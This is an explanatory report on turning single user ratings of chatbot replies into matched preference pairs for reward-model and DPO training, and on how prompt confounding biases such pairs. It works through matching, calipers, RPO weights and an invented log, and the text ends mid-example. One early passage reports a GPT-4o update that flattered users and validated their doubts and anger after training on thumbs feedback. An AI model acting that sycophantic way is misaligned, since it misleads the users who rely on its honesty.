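# Preference Pairs Built by Matching Single Ratings, and How Confounding Enters Them

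## Single ratings, preference pairs and the idea of a fair comparison

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a person's judgement of which response is better. Developers of AI chat systems use large collections of these pairs to train the language models that write the replies, so that the models give answers people like. Ordinary use of a chat system produces mostly single ratings and rarely pairs. In a single rating, a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response to one prompt without seeing an alternative. One way to get more pairs is to take a response that a user approved, search the log for a disapproved response to a similar prompt, and join the two into a matched pair, with the approved response labelled as better.

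The two halves of a matched pair differ in more than the response. Different people may have written the prompts, and one may have asked for something much harder. Statisticians call it confounding when such differences produce a result that looks like an effect of the thing being studied. Most of the tools for finding confounding in preference data come from medicine and economics, where researchers have long dealt with it.

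### What a click records

When someone clicks a thumbs button in Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, the company stores the whole conversation, along with any custom style or preferences, for up to five years. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for Anthropic's consumer products, the company unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may train models on it. Each record therefore holds a prompt with its history, a response, and a thumbs up or down. It would be hard to tell from such records alone whether two ratings came from the same person.

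Companies do train on these clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for which the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed this behaviour to several changes in combination, not the clicks alone. It still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

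Clicks are also rare. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, cite an earlier figure of 1–3% for the share of users willing to give explicit feedback. Direct counts are at the low end of that range or below it, though they count turns and conversations, not users. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and these ratings fell in 2% of conversations. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant (0.16%). In the same sessions they identified more than 10,000 cases of users repeating a question, so the absence of a thumbs-down is poor evidence that a user was content.

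Both teams give much the same explanation, that clicking interrupts users and gives them little in return. Those who click anyway are unlikely to be typical, and Wang and colleagues note that they often hold extreme opinions.

The second response is usually missing because the service never generated it. Hong and colleagues point out that users typically deal with one response at a time. OpenAI, however, lists side-by-side comparisons among the measures it uses when it tests a new model on a small number of users. Logs also occasionally contain something close to a natural pair, when a user complains, the system tries again, and the user likes the new answer. Wang and colleagues count 491 such cases among 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT (0.55%), using satisfaction labels assigned by a language model. These are not quite two answers to the same prompt, because the system generated the second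 answer after receiving the complaint.

Texts with a single rating, by contrast, are plentiful. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, reported that Hugging Face, a public repository, had thousands of datasets with one outcome per text but fewer than 50 of paired responses. Some training methods use single ratings directly, but the most familiar ones need pairs for mathematical reasons.

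### Reward, the Bradley–Terry model and DPO

Training on preference pairs usually starts from a reward, a number r(x, y) that expresses how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. Nobody observes this number. The Bradley–Terry model connects it to something observable, the probability that a person prefers one response to another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

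Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y₁ equal the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The formula contains a single x. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly define preference data as triplets: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To learn from them, developers can train a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by minimising the average over all triplets of

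−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This loss is small when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so same-prompt pairs cannot settle whether an answer to one prompt deserves more reward than an answer to another. If we add 5 to the reward of every response to every writing prompt, comparisons between responses to the same writing prompt don't change, but each writing response gains 5 points on every coding response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences between responses to the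 same prompt.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. The derivation begins with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: find a language model π that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model π₀, where a constant β sets the price of straying. The best such model has a known form,

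π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

in which Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is expensive to estimate, since it runs over every response the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt. In the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt it appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out. What remains is the DPO loss, again averaged over the triplets:

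−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the current model ranks wrongly.

Suppose the chosen response answers prompt x and the rejected response answers a different prompt x′. The difference in reward then includes β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′), which need not be zero and which the DPO loss leaves out. DPO is practical because these terms cancel when both responses answer the same prompt. Whether they come close enough to cancelling for similar prompts depends partly on the data, and stating this precisely requires an account of when a comparison between different cases is fair.

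### What makes a comparison fair

The standard cautionary example compares two treatments for kidney stones. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes the data, which cover 350 patients who had open surgery and 350 whose surgeons removed the stones through a small puncture.

| Stones | Open surgery, successes | Puncture, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
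| 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Puncture has a better record than open surgery overall, but a worse one for both small and large stones. This happens because most patients with small stones, which are easier to treat, had the puncture, while most patients with large stones had open surgery. The overall figures therefore compare mostly easy cases with mostly hard ones.

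Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (Yao, Chu and colleagues, 2020) gives each unit (here a patient) one potential outcome for every treatment, which is the result if the patient received that treatment. The effect of choosing surgery over puncture for that patient is the difference between the two potential outcomes. We can observe only one of them, because the patient has only one of the treatments; the other is counterfactual. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) therefore treats estimating causal effects as a missing data problem.

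If doctors assigned treatments at random, the two groups would differ only by chance, and each group's outcomes could show how the other would have fared under the other treatment. Without random assignment, there may be a confounder, a variable such as stone size that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Confounding can severely distort an estimate. In the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the estimated effect of a job-training programme on earnings is −8,506 before adjusting for participants' backgrounds and +1,068 after.

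Matching is meant to recover the fair comparison by pairing units with similar confounder values. In the kidney data, we can pair each of the 87 surgery patients with small stones with a puncture patient who also had small stones, and each of the 80 puncture patients with large stones with a surgery patient who also had large stones. If we draw the partners at random from the larger groups, the expected success rates in these 167 pairs are 83.5% for open surgery and 78.1% for puncture. This reverses the order of the two treatments in the unmatched data, but it leaves out 366 of the 700 patients.

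The repair depends on two conditions. First, the matching must not miss any other confounder, such as the patient's general health, except to the extent that it varies with stone size. Second, the treatments must overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either one. If surgeons had used open surgery for every large stone, no puncture patient could have been matched with those cases. Matches also become scarce when people must be matched on many variables at once. Stuart cites a 1947 study of 671 treated and 523 untreated people in which only 23 pairs agreed exactly on six characteristics.

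The same framework applies to chat logs. The unit is a user with a particular prompt at a particular moment, the treatment is the response the system shows, and the potential outcomes are the ratings this user would give to each response the system might have shown. The log contains only one of those ratings. A same-prompt pair comes close to providing two of them, whereas a matched pair replaces the missing rating with one from a different prompt and often a different person.

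The prompt is the obvious confounder, since it shapes the response and can also affect the chance of approval directly. Readers can be confounders too. Lin and colleagues give the example of people who use hate speech, who are more likely to engage with hateful texts and to rate them well. The average rating of such a text among its readers is therefore higher than it would be if everyone rated it. Randomly assigning texts to readers, which is common on crowdsourcing platforms, removes this difference. Chat logs lack this random assignment because users write the prompts that lead to the responses.

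The hospital analogy is imperfect because medical researchers form groups by treatment and compare outcomes only afterwards, whereas matched preference pairs begin with the outcome. Stuart warns against letting outcomes play any part in the matching. Here, the ratings sort the log into an approved and a disapproved set, and each pair takes one item from each, so overlap means that each kind of prompt occurs in both sets. Anything that makes approval more likely, whether a better response or an easier prompt, will then tend to be more common in the approved set. In the test data of Hong and colleagues, users' messages averaged 39 characters in the well-received cases and 26 in the badly received ones. This gap is in the prompts rather than the responses, though the selection process may have contributed to it.

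### A log of 2,000 rated chats

An invented log of 2,000 chats, each with one rating, illustrates the effect of such differences. Users asked for help with writing in 1,000 chats and with code in the other 1,000. They approved 70% of the writing responses and 30% of the coding responses. Half of the coding prompts were easy and half were hard, and users approved 50% of the responses to the easy prompts and 10% of the responses to the hard ones.

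| Prompts | Chats | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Coding, easy | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Coding, hard | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The approved set therefore contains 700 writing and 300 coding responses, and the disapproved set contains 300 writing and 700 coding responses. At the click rate Nam and colleagues observed, it would take about 360,000 turns to collect a log of this size.

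The example also assumes that all 2,000 responses are equally good for what each prompt allows. A user with a difficult coding prompt may be unhappy with any answer the system could give, but no response in the log is better or worse than another attempt at the same prompt would have been. This is unrealistic but useful because it fixes the right answer in advance. A rater who saw two such responses to one prompt would favour each with a probability of 50%, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a reward difference of zero. Any systematic preference in pairs from this log must then come from something other than the quality of the responses. The example can therefore test whether an approved and a disapproved response, paired because their prompts look alike, can stand in for a comparison that no user made.

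## How retrieval turns single ratings into pairs

To build a matched pair, a program compares the prompt of an approved response with the prompts of disapproved ones, checks whether the closest one is similar enough, and if so, writes out the pair. At each step, the program's designers face a choice that statisticians also face when matching patients, and each option reduces either the number of pairs or their quality.

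### Finding a neighbour

Programs usually measure the similarity of prompts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a small neural network, the encoder, computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two prompts with embeddings u and v, the cosine distance is

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, close to 1 when the texts have little in common, and never more than 2. A computer can calculate the million distances (1,000 × 1,000) for the invented log in moments. For logs with millions of entries, engineers use an index that finds close neighbours quickly but sometimes misses the closest one.

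The designers must also decide which text to embed. In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on comparisons across similar prompts. They tried measuring similarity from the prompt alone and from the prompt and response together, and chose the prompt alone. They scored each model by its win rate, the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Adding the response raised the win rate from 78.52% to 80.86% on dialogues like those in the training data, but lowered it from 38.88% to 35.47% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a broader set of 805 instructions.

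Causal inference gives another reason for that choice. The response is the treatment here, and matching on it pairs approved responses with similar disapproved ones, which removes some of the difference the pair should show. In long conversations even the prompt is ambiguous, because a last message such as "make it shorter" resembles every other request to shorten something, whatever the text.

The choice of encoder also matters, though it is hard to say how much. Yin and colleagues tested three encoders at three settings each and found win rates from 65.23% to 68.75%. On their 256 test prompts, that is a difference of nine prompts between the best and worst results. A more basic worry is that encoders represent what a text is about and may miss how difficult it is. A request to prove that √2 is irrational has almost the same wording as one for π, but the proof for π is far harder.

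### Choosing among partners

Suppose that two approved responses answered requests for a wedding toast and a wedding invitation, and that two disapproved ones answered requests for a best man's speech and a retirement speech. The distances between the prompts are:

| Approved | Best man's speech (disapproved) | Retirement speech (disapproved) |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding toast | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Wedding invitation | 0.12 | 0.35 |

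A greedy program goes down the approved list and gives each response the nearest partner still available. If it starts with the toast, it pairs the toast with the best man's speech, which leaves only the retirement speech for the invitation, at a distance of 0.35. An optimal assignment minimises the total distance, so it pairs the toast with the retirement speech and the invitation with the best man's speech, for a total of 0.27 instead of 0.45. The greedy program would have found the same pairs if it had started with the invitation, so its output depends on the order of the list, which is usually arbitrary. Optimal assignment avoids this but takes longer, and the running time of the standard algorithms grows roughly with the cube of the number of items.

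If a disapproved response can be used more than once, both approved responses can be paired with the best man's speech, and greedy and optimal matching give the same result. Reuse makes the matches closer, but a few disapproved responses then appear in a large share of the pairs. One in a crowded part of the embedding space could become the rejected half of dozens of pairs, and if its user clicked the wrong button, every one of those pairs would repeat the mistake.

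In the invented log, 700 approved responses but only 300 disapproved ones concern writing. If the program must find a partner for every approved response and can't reuse partners, at least 400 approved writing responses are paired with disapproved coding responses. Exact matching on topic prevents this by requiring both prompts to belong to the same category. Without reuse, it yields 300 writing pairs and 300 coding pairs, and discards 800 of the 2,000 responses. With reuse, it yields 1,000 pairs, but each disapproved writing response appears 2.3 times on average and at least 400 disapproved coding responses go unused.

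These two datasets describe different populations. Half the pairs in the smaller one concern writing, compared with 70% in the larger one, which follows the mix of prompts on the approved side. A developer who wants the model to improve at coding might still prefer the smaller one. Exact matching also needs a topic label for every prompt, and it doesn't control for differences within a topic, such as between easy and hard coding prompts.

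The program could also give each approved response several partners. With three partners each, 1,000 approved responses would yield 3,000 pairs, but not three times as much information, because the three pairs for each response share one click on the approved side. The second and third neighbours are also further away than the first. If the number of partners varies, each pair should get less weight when its approved response has more partners. Otherwise, approved responses to common prompts will dominate the training.

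In all these schemes, the nearest available prompt may still be a poor match. Statisticians guard against this with a caliper, which is the maximum distance allowed between matched items. With a caliper of 0.20, the greedy program that starts with the toast produces one pair and leaves the invitation unmatched, while optimal assignment still produces two.

A caliper systematically excludes approved responses whose prompts have no close counterpart on the disapproved side, perhaps because users nearly always like the answers to such prompts. The remaining pairs cover only the prompts on which users are divided. The right width for the caliper is also unclear, since cosine distance has no natural unit and the same two prompts may be 0.2 apart under one encoder and 0.4 under another. A developer would have to read pairs at various distances and judge where they stop being comparable.

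### Own-prompt and moved-prompt pairs

Once the program has accepted a partner, it can write the pair in two ways. Suppose the approved response y⁺ answers prompt x, and the disapproved response y⁻ answers a similar prompt x′. In an own-prompt pair, the program keeps each response with the prompt it answered and labels (x, y⁺) as better than (x′, y⁻). In a moved-prompt pair, the program puts both responses under x and labels y⁺ as the better answer to x.

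The moved-prompt version has the form of an ordinary preference triplet, so any software for reward models or DPO accepts it. But no user ever rated y⁻ as an answer to x. Suppose x asks how to reverse a list in Python, x′ asks how to reverse a string in Java, and the Java answer got a thumbs-down because its code didn't run. The Java answer is rightly rejected under the Python question, but it would also be rightly rejected there if the code had run and the user had given it a thumbs-up. A model can therefore learn to predict the label by checking which response fits the question, without learning anything about working code.

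This may be exactly what a developer wants. In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a model to comment on wrong answers in school mathematics. Their data came from a learning platform where teachers had written a message for each of the three wrong options in a multiple-choice question. For each wrong option, the researchers made three pairs with the teacher's message for that option as the chosen response. The rejected responses were the messages for the other two wrong options and one message from a random question.

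Teachers wrote these messages, which were generally good. Within a question, each message is the chosen response when it appears with the wrong answer it was written for and a rejected response when it appears with another. The label therefore can't be predicted from a message's general quality, only from whether it addresses the mistake this student made. Scarlatos and colleagues consider messages from the same question particularly useful because they often contain the same numbers and are hard to tell from the right one.

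One version of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters learned only from pairs ranked by GPT-4's scores on a five-part rubric, and another also learned from the mismatched messages. GPT-4 then scored both versions' feedback on the same rubric.

| Share of messages that… | Scored pairs only | With mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| are correct and relevant | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| do not reveal the answer | 0.93 | 0.96 |
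| make a useful suggestion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| identify the student's error | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| have a positive tone | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The largest gain was in correctness, which the rubric defines to include relevance to the question and the student's answer. Tone, which has little to do with relevance, became less positive. The second model had more training data, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data alone, but the pattern is consistent with the model learning from the pairs to stick to the question.

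In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added responses borrowed from random other prompts to a set of 700,000 ordinary pairs, to stop a reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length or formatting. They made relevance an explicit rule, so that a response written for the prompt always beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses tie. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain was largest on difficult chat comparisons (from 51.54% to 65.57%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The original pairs still supply human judgements about quality, which a dataset made entirely of moved-prompt pairs would lack.

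The problem shrinks as the prompts get closer. If x and x′ are two wordings of the same question, the moved response is a real answer to x, and the pair is nearly a same-prompt pair. A tight caliper therefore matters even more for moved-prompt pairs.

Own-prompt pairs avoid the problem by keeping every response with the question it answered. A reward model can train on them directly by scoring (x, y⁺) and (x′, y⁻) separately and taking the difference. Training on them with DPO requires ignoring a term that no longer cancels when the prompts differ. Both methods still leave open whether it makes sense to compare answers to different questions.

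Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the mathematics of reward models does not require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt, and that comparisons across prompts can even be easier to label. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward between two responses is large, and the gap is larger on average when the responses answer different prompts. In one of their worked cases, 67.5% of labels on same-prompt pairs are correct, and doubling the variance of the rewards raises this to 72.5%. In experiments with six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on randomly paired prompts outperformed those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was greatest where the responses to a single prompt were very similar.

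In those experiments, however, an existing reward model judged each pair by scoring both responses on one scale, so the label reflected an actual comparison. Retrieval joins two separate clicks without comparing the responses, and the clicks usually come from people with different standards for a good answer. Sun and colleagues show that a reward model can learn from own-prompt pairs when the labels are sound, but they leave open whether two unrelated clicks amount to a sound label.

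### Relative Preference Optimization

Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), introduced by Yin and colleagues in 2024, is the most fully developed method for training on pairs from similar prompts. They illustrate it with a request to explain photosynthesis and another to describe the importance of sunlight for plants. They reason that a poor answer to the sunlight question is also less suitable for the photosynthesis question. In the formulas, each response keeps its own prompt, although the example sounds like a moved-prompt pair.

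RPO compares responses within the same training batch instead of searching the whole dataset for partners. If a batch contains M approved and N disapproved responses, RPO arranges all M × N combinations in a contrast matrix, with a row for each approved response and a column for each disapproved one. If the data consist of same-prompt pairs, those pairs lie on the diagonal, and DPO would use only them.

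Let gᵢ⁺ = log [π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)] be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of approved response i, and let gⱼ⁻ be the same quantity for disapproved response j under its own prompt. With dᵢⱼ as the cosine distance between the two prompts, the weight of each combination is

ωᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all N disapproved responses in the batch. The published formula uses the cosine itself in place of the distance, which would favour unrelated prompts, but the accompanying code uses one minus the cosine, as here. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour close prompts: a low τ concentrates them on the nearest ones, and a high τ spreads them evenly. The loss is

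L = −(1/MN) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( ωᵢⱼ β (gᵢ⁺ − gⱼ⁻) )

Minimising it raises the probability of approved responses and lowers that of disapproved ones, with more force where the prompts are similar.

The weights in each row add up to one, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Adding the same amount to every distance in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. They therefore depend on how much closer one partner is than another, and not on whether any of them is close. Here are the weights for an approved response with eight possible partners, at the two temperatures that Yin and colleagues used in their main experiments:

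| Distance to nearest partner | Distance to each of the other seven | Weight on nearest, τ = 0.75 | Weight on nearest, τ = 0.5 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical, although one response has eight close partners and the other has none. RPO has no caliper, and an approved response whose partners are all distant gets as much weight as any other. It also has as much influence on training. When training begins, π equals π₀ and every g is zero, so the derivative of a single term with respect to gᵢ⁺, ignoring the constant 1/MN, is −ωᵢⱼβ/2. Summed over a row, this is −β/2 whatever the distances are.

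*Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which adapts the method to image generators, treats each row as a plan for transporting one unit of mass from an approved item to the disapproved ones, with ωᵢⱼ as the share that goes to item j. The whole unit must be distributed, however far away those items are. The plan doesn't limit how much a single disapproved item can receive, so RPO can reuse the same item any number of times within a batch. To add a caliper, a developer could set the weights of items beyond some distance to zero before normalising, and skip any row with no nonzero weights left.

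Even in the first row of weights, where one partner has the identical prompt and the other seven are unrelated, the unrelated ones together receive 65% of the weight at τ = 0.75. One reason Yin and colleagues give for ignoring the term that fails to cancel in DPO is that dissimilar prompts will have small weights. That holds only if the batch also contains more similar prompts.

A batch often won't contain a close match. Yin and colleagues built each matrix on a single graphics processor, from at most eight responses of each kind. If a topic makes up 1% of the disapproved responses, a random batch of eight has a 92% chance of containing none on that topic. A larger matrix seems to help. In their tests, the win rate was 71.48% with two responses of each kind per processor, about 74.6% with four or six, and 78.52% with eight. They propose combining batches across processors. Searching the whole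 log would provide even more candidates and make it practical to reject poor matches.

### The results and what the test could detect

Yin and colleagues evaluated RPO mainly on Anthropic-HH, a collection of 170,000 dialogues, each with two responses and a person's choice between them. They measured win rates against the chosen responses. With Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, DPO's win rate was 72.26%. Weighting every combination in the matrix equally lowered this to 68.36%, while putting 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs and spreading the rest evenly gave 69.92%. With weights based on embeddings, RPO reached 75.00% on what the team called unpaired data and 78.52% on paired data. They concluded that only comparisons between related prompts are useful.

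The differences between these win rates are uncertain because the test used only 256 prompts. DPO won on 185 of them, unpaired RPO on 192 and paired RPO on 201. Chance alone typically moves a win rate near 75% by about 2.7 percentage points, which is the size of the gap between DPO and unpaired RPO.

The paired result is also hard to explain from the weights. If the other seven prompts in a batch are mostly unrelated, as is likely in a random sample of 170,000 dialogues, then at τ = 0.5 the same-prompt pair gets about half the weight and the others share the rest almost evenly. That share lies between the 12.5% and 80% given by the two simpler schemes, both of which did worse than DPO. Either the occasional related prompt is very informative, or the result is largely due to chance.

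Some of RPO's advantage over DPO could come from a smaller effective β rather than from the additional comparisons. The weight ωᵢⱼ multiplies β inside the logistic function, so a smaller weight works like a smaller β. With equal weights on eight partners, the nominal β of 0.1 becomes 0.0125. DPO itself improved as β fell, from 58.59% at 0.8 to 64.85% at 0.5 and 72.26% at 0.1, but Yin and colleagues reported no run below 0.1. However, equal weighting also reduces the effective β, and it did not benefit.

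Results for other models and tasks were mixed. The table includes Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single ratings without pairing them.

| Win rate (%) | LLaMA2-7B, dialogue | LLaMA2-13B, dialogue | Mistral-7B, dialogue | Mistral-7B, summaries | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
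| RPO, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
| RPO, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

The order of the methods changes with LLaMA2-7B, where unpaired RPO did worse than DPO and much worse than KTO. KTO also did slightly better than unpaired RPO with the larger LLaMA2 model, but much worse with Mistral-7B. These results therefore don't show whether KTO or unpaired RPO is the better choice for someone who has only single ratings.

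Yin and colleagues made the unpaired data by splitting the same-prompt pairs, not by taking single ratings from a log. They separated each pair into the prompt with its chosen response and the prompt with its rejected response, shuffled everything, and drew equal numbers of both for each batch. Every prompt therefore appears once on the approved side and once on the disapproved side. If the invented log were built this way, each side would have 1,000 writing prompts, 500 easy coding prompts and 500 hard ones.

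Under these conditions the prompt can't be a confounder. A hard prompt may lead to worse responses, but it contributes one response to each side, so it favors neither. A single batch may combine approved answers to easy questions with disapproved answers to hard ones, but the next may do the opposite, and the differences average out over many batches. The 75.00% win rate is evidence that the RPO loss can learn from shuffled responses when both sides contain the same prompts, but it isn't evidence about what happens when one side has mostly writing and the other mostly code.

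The labels also differ. In Anthropic-HH, a person preferred the chosen response to an alternative, but it may still be poor. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single response, not comparing it to another.

Splitting pairs is common practice. Yin and colleagues followed the example of KTO's developers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes the same step in a comparison of two methods for unpaired data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a somewhat harder test, in which no prompt appears on both sides. A reward model trained on this data to predict individual labels lost only 3% in accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt. But these labels also came from comparing responses to the same prompt, so the two sides still had the same mix of prompts on average, unless the prompt influenced which of the two responses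 was kept.

A more revealing test would start with human-judged pairs of responses to the same prompt and keep one response per prompt, with approval more likely for easy prompts, as in a real log. The experimenters could then match the remaining responses by similarity and compare the implied preferences with the original human judgements.

### Other ways of pairing across prompts

Responses can also be paired by rank instead of by prompt similarity. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) presents a method that sorts the approved and disapproved responses separately by how much training has raised their log-probability (g in the notation above), then compares the two sorted lists. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the aim is for the approved responses to have the higher value at every quantile. The lowest approved value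 should exceed the lowest disapproved value, the approved median should exceed the disapproved median, and so on. The method ignores prompts when it matches responses, so the sorting does not correct for one list having easier prompts than the other.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used similarity in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, where they trained language models to predict which book, song or game a user would choose next. The prompt is the user's history, the chosen response is the item the user picked next, and the rejected responses are random items the user had not interacted with. To get more rejected items without more computation, the method reuses those of other users in the batch, along with the scores the model has already computed under those users' histories. This report calls the resulting pairs own-prompt pairs.

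Ding and colleagues warn that a score computed for a science-fiction fan may not suit someone who prefers romantic comedies, so their method uses scores only from the K most similar users. Unlike the weights in RPO, this excludes most of the batch. The K nearest users qualify even if none is close, so the rule isn't a caliper. The complete method, which also adjusts how strongly each rejected item counts, improved recommendations by 13% on three public datasets. But the rejected items were chosen at random, not because users disliked them, so the result provides little evidence about thumbs-down ratings.

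Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, enlarge small preference datasets by adding noise to embeddings that represent a prompt and response together. Their formula for the enlarged dataset can pair any preferred embedding with any non-preferred one, even if the prompts are unrelated. Their theoretical guarantee covers only synthetic pairs whose two halves derive from the same original pair. When they expanded 1,000 pairs eightfold, the responses their reward model selected scored an average of 2.20 on a separate reward model, up from 1.43. The original data were again same-prompt pairs, so each prompt appeared on both the preferred and non-preferred sides.

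*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline for sparse feedback from real users in which a language model writes the missing response to the same prompt, instead of retrieving one. The model starts from the response a user rated. It spoils that response's strengths if the pair needs a worse response, or corrects its weaknesses if the pair needs a better one. The pipeline can also sample new responses from different versions of the model, and in both cases another language model checks the resulting pair. Pairs that included real user behaviour were 92% accurate, compared with 83% for purely synthetic ones. Generating the missing response keeps the prompt fixed, which retrieval can't do, but a user has seen only one of the two responses.

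## What a matched pair says about the two responses

When a program pairs an approved response with a disapproved one, it records the first as better than the second, a comparison neither user made. The two clicks still provide some evidence about the two responses, and we can work out how much using elementary probability.

### From two ratings to one preference

Suppose users approve response i with probability pᵢ and response j with probability pⱼ. Write aᵢ and aⱼ for the corresponding log-odds, so that pᵢ = σ(aᵢ). Two people rate the responses independently. A matched pair can arise only if they disagree, which can happen in two ways:

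P(thumbs-up for i, thumbs-down for j) = pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

P(thumbs-up for j, thumbs-down for i) = pⱼ(1 − pᵢ)

The first probability divided by the second is exp(aᵢ − aⱼ). Given that exactly one response got a thumbs-up, therefore,

P(the thumbs-up went to i) = σ(aᵢ − aⱼ)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-odds of approval in place of the reward. A reward model that trains on matched pairs estimates a, and the value of the exercise depends on what a contains. A simple assumption is that it has two parts,

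a(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x)

where q is the quality of the response as an answer to its prompt, and b is the prompt effect, which raises or lowers the chance of approval whatever the response. The split needs a convention, because we could add a constant to q for every response to a prompt and subtract it from b. Let q be zero for a response of the usual standard for its prompt. In the invented log, q is then zero throughout, and b is 0.85 for writing, 0 for easy coding and −2.20 for hard coding.

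If both responses answer the same prompt, b cancels and the implied preference is σ(q(x, yᵢ) − q(x, yⱼ)), as it should be. If they answer different prompts, it is

σ( q(xᵢ, yᵢ) − q(xⱼ, yⱼ) + b(xᵢ) − b(xⱼ) )

For a writing response and a response to a hard coding prompt from the log, this gives the writing response a 95% chance of being better. For responses to an easy and a hard coding prompt, it gives the easy prompt's response a 90% chance. The correct figure for both is 50%. Exact matching on topic removes the first error but not the second. If a program draws partners at random within coding, about 60% of the coding pairs combine an easy prompt with a hard one, and in 90% of those the approved response belongs to the easy prompt.

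The formula is exact for a program that picks two chats by their prompts and keeps the pair if the ratings differ. It can be somewhat inaccurate for nearest-neighbour retrieval, because j may be the closest partner for i without i being the closest partner for j.

Some evidence suggests that prompts shift rewards in roughly this way. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) found that both the best and the worst of several responses had lower rewards when the instructions were low-quality than when they were high-quality. However, those rewards came from a reward model, and same-prompt training data do not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt, so part of the gap could be arbitrary.

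### A case–control study of responses

This is the design epidemiologists call a matched case–control study. To learn whether smoking causes lung cancer, early researchers matched each patient who had the disease with a patient of the same age and sex who did not, and asked both about their smoking. In preference data, the approved responses are the cases and the disapproved ones are the controls. The prompt takes the place of age and sex, and features of the response, such as length, take the place of smoking.

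The alternative is to start from the feature. A researcher would match long responses with short responses to similar prompts, and only then look at how often users approved each kind. Suppose there are 100 responses of each kind, all to nearly identical prompts:
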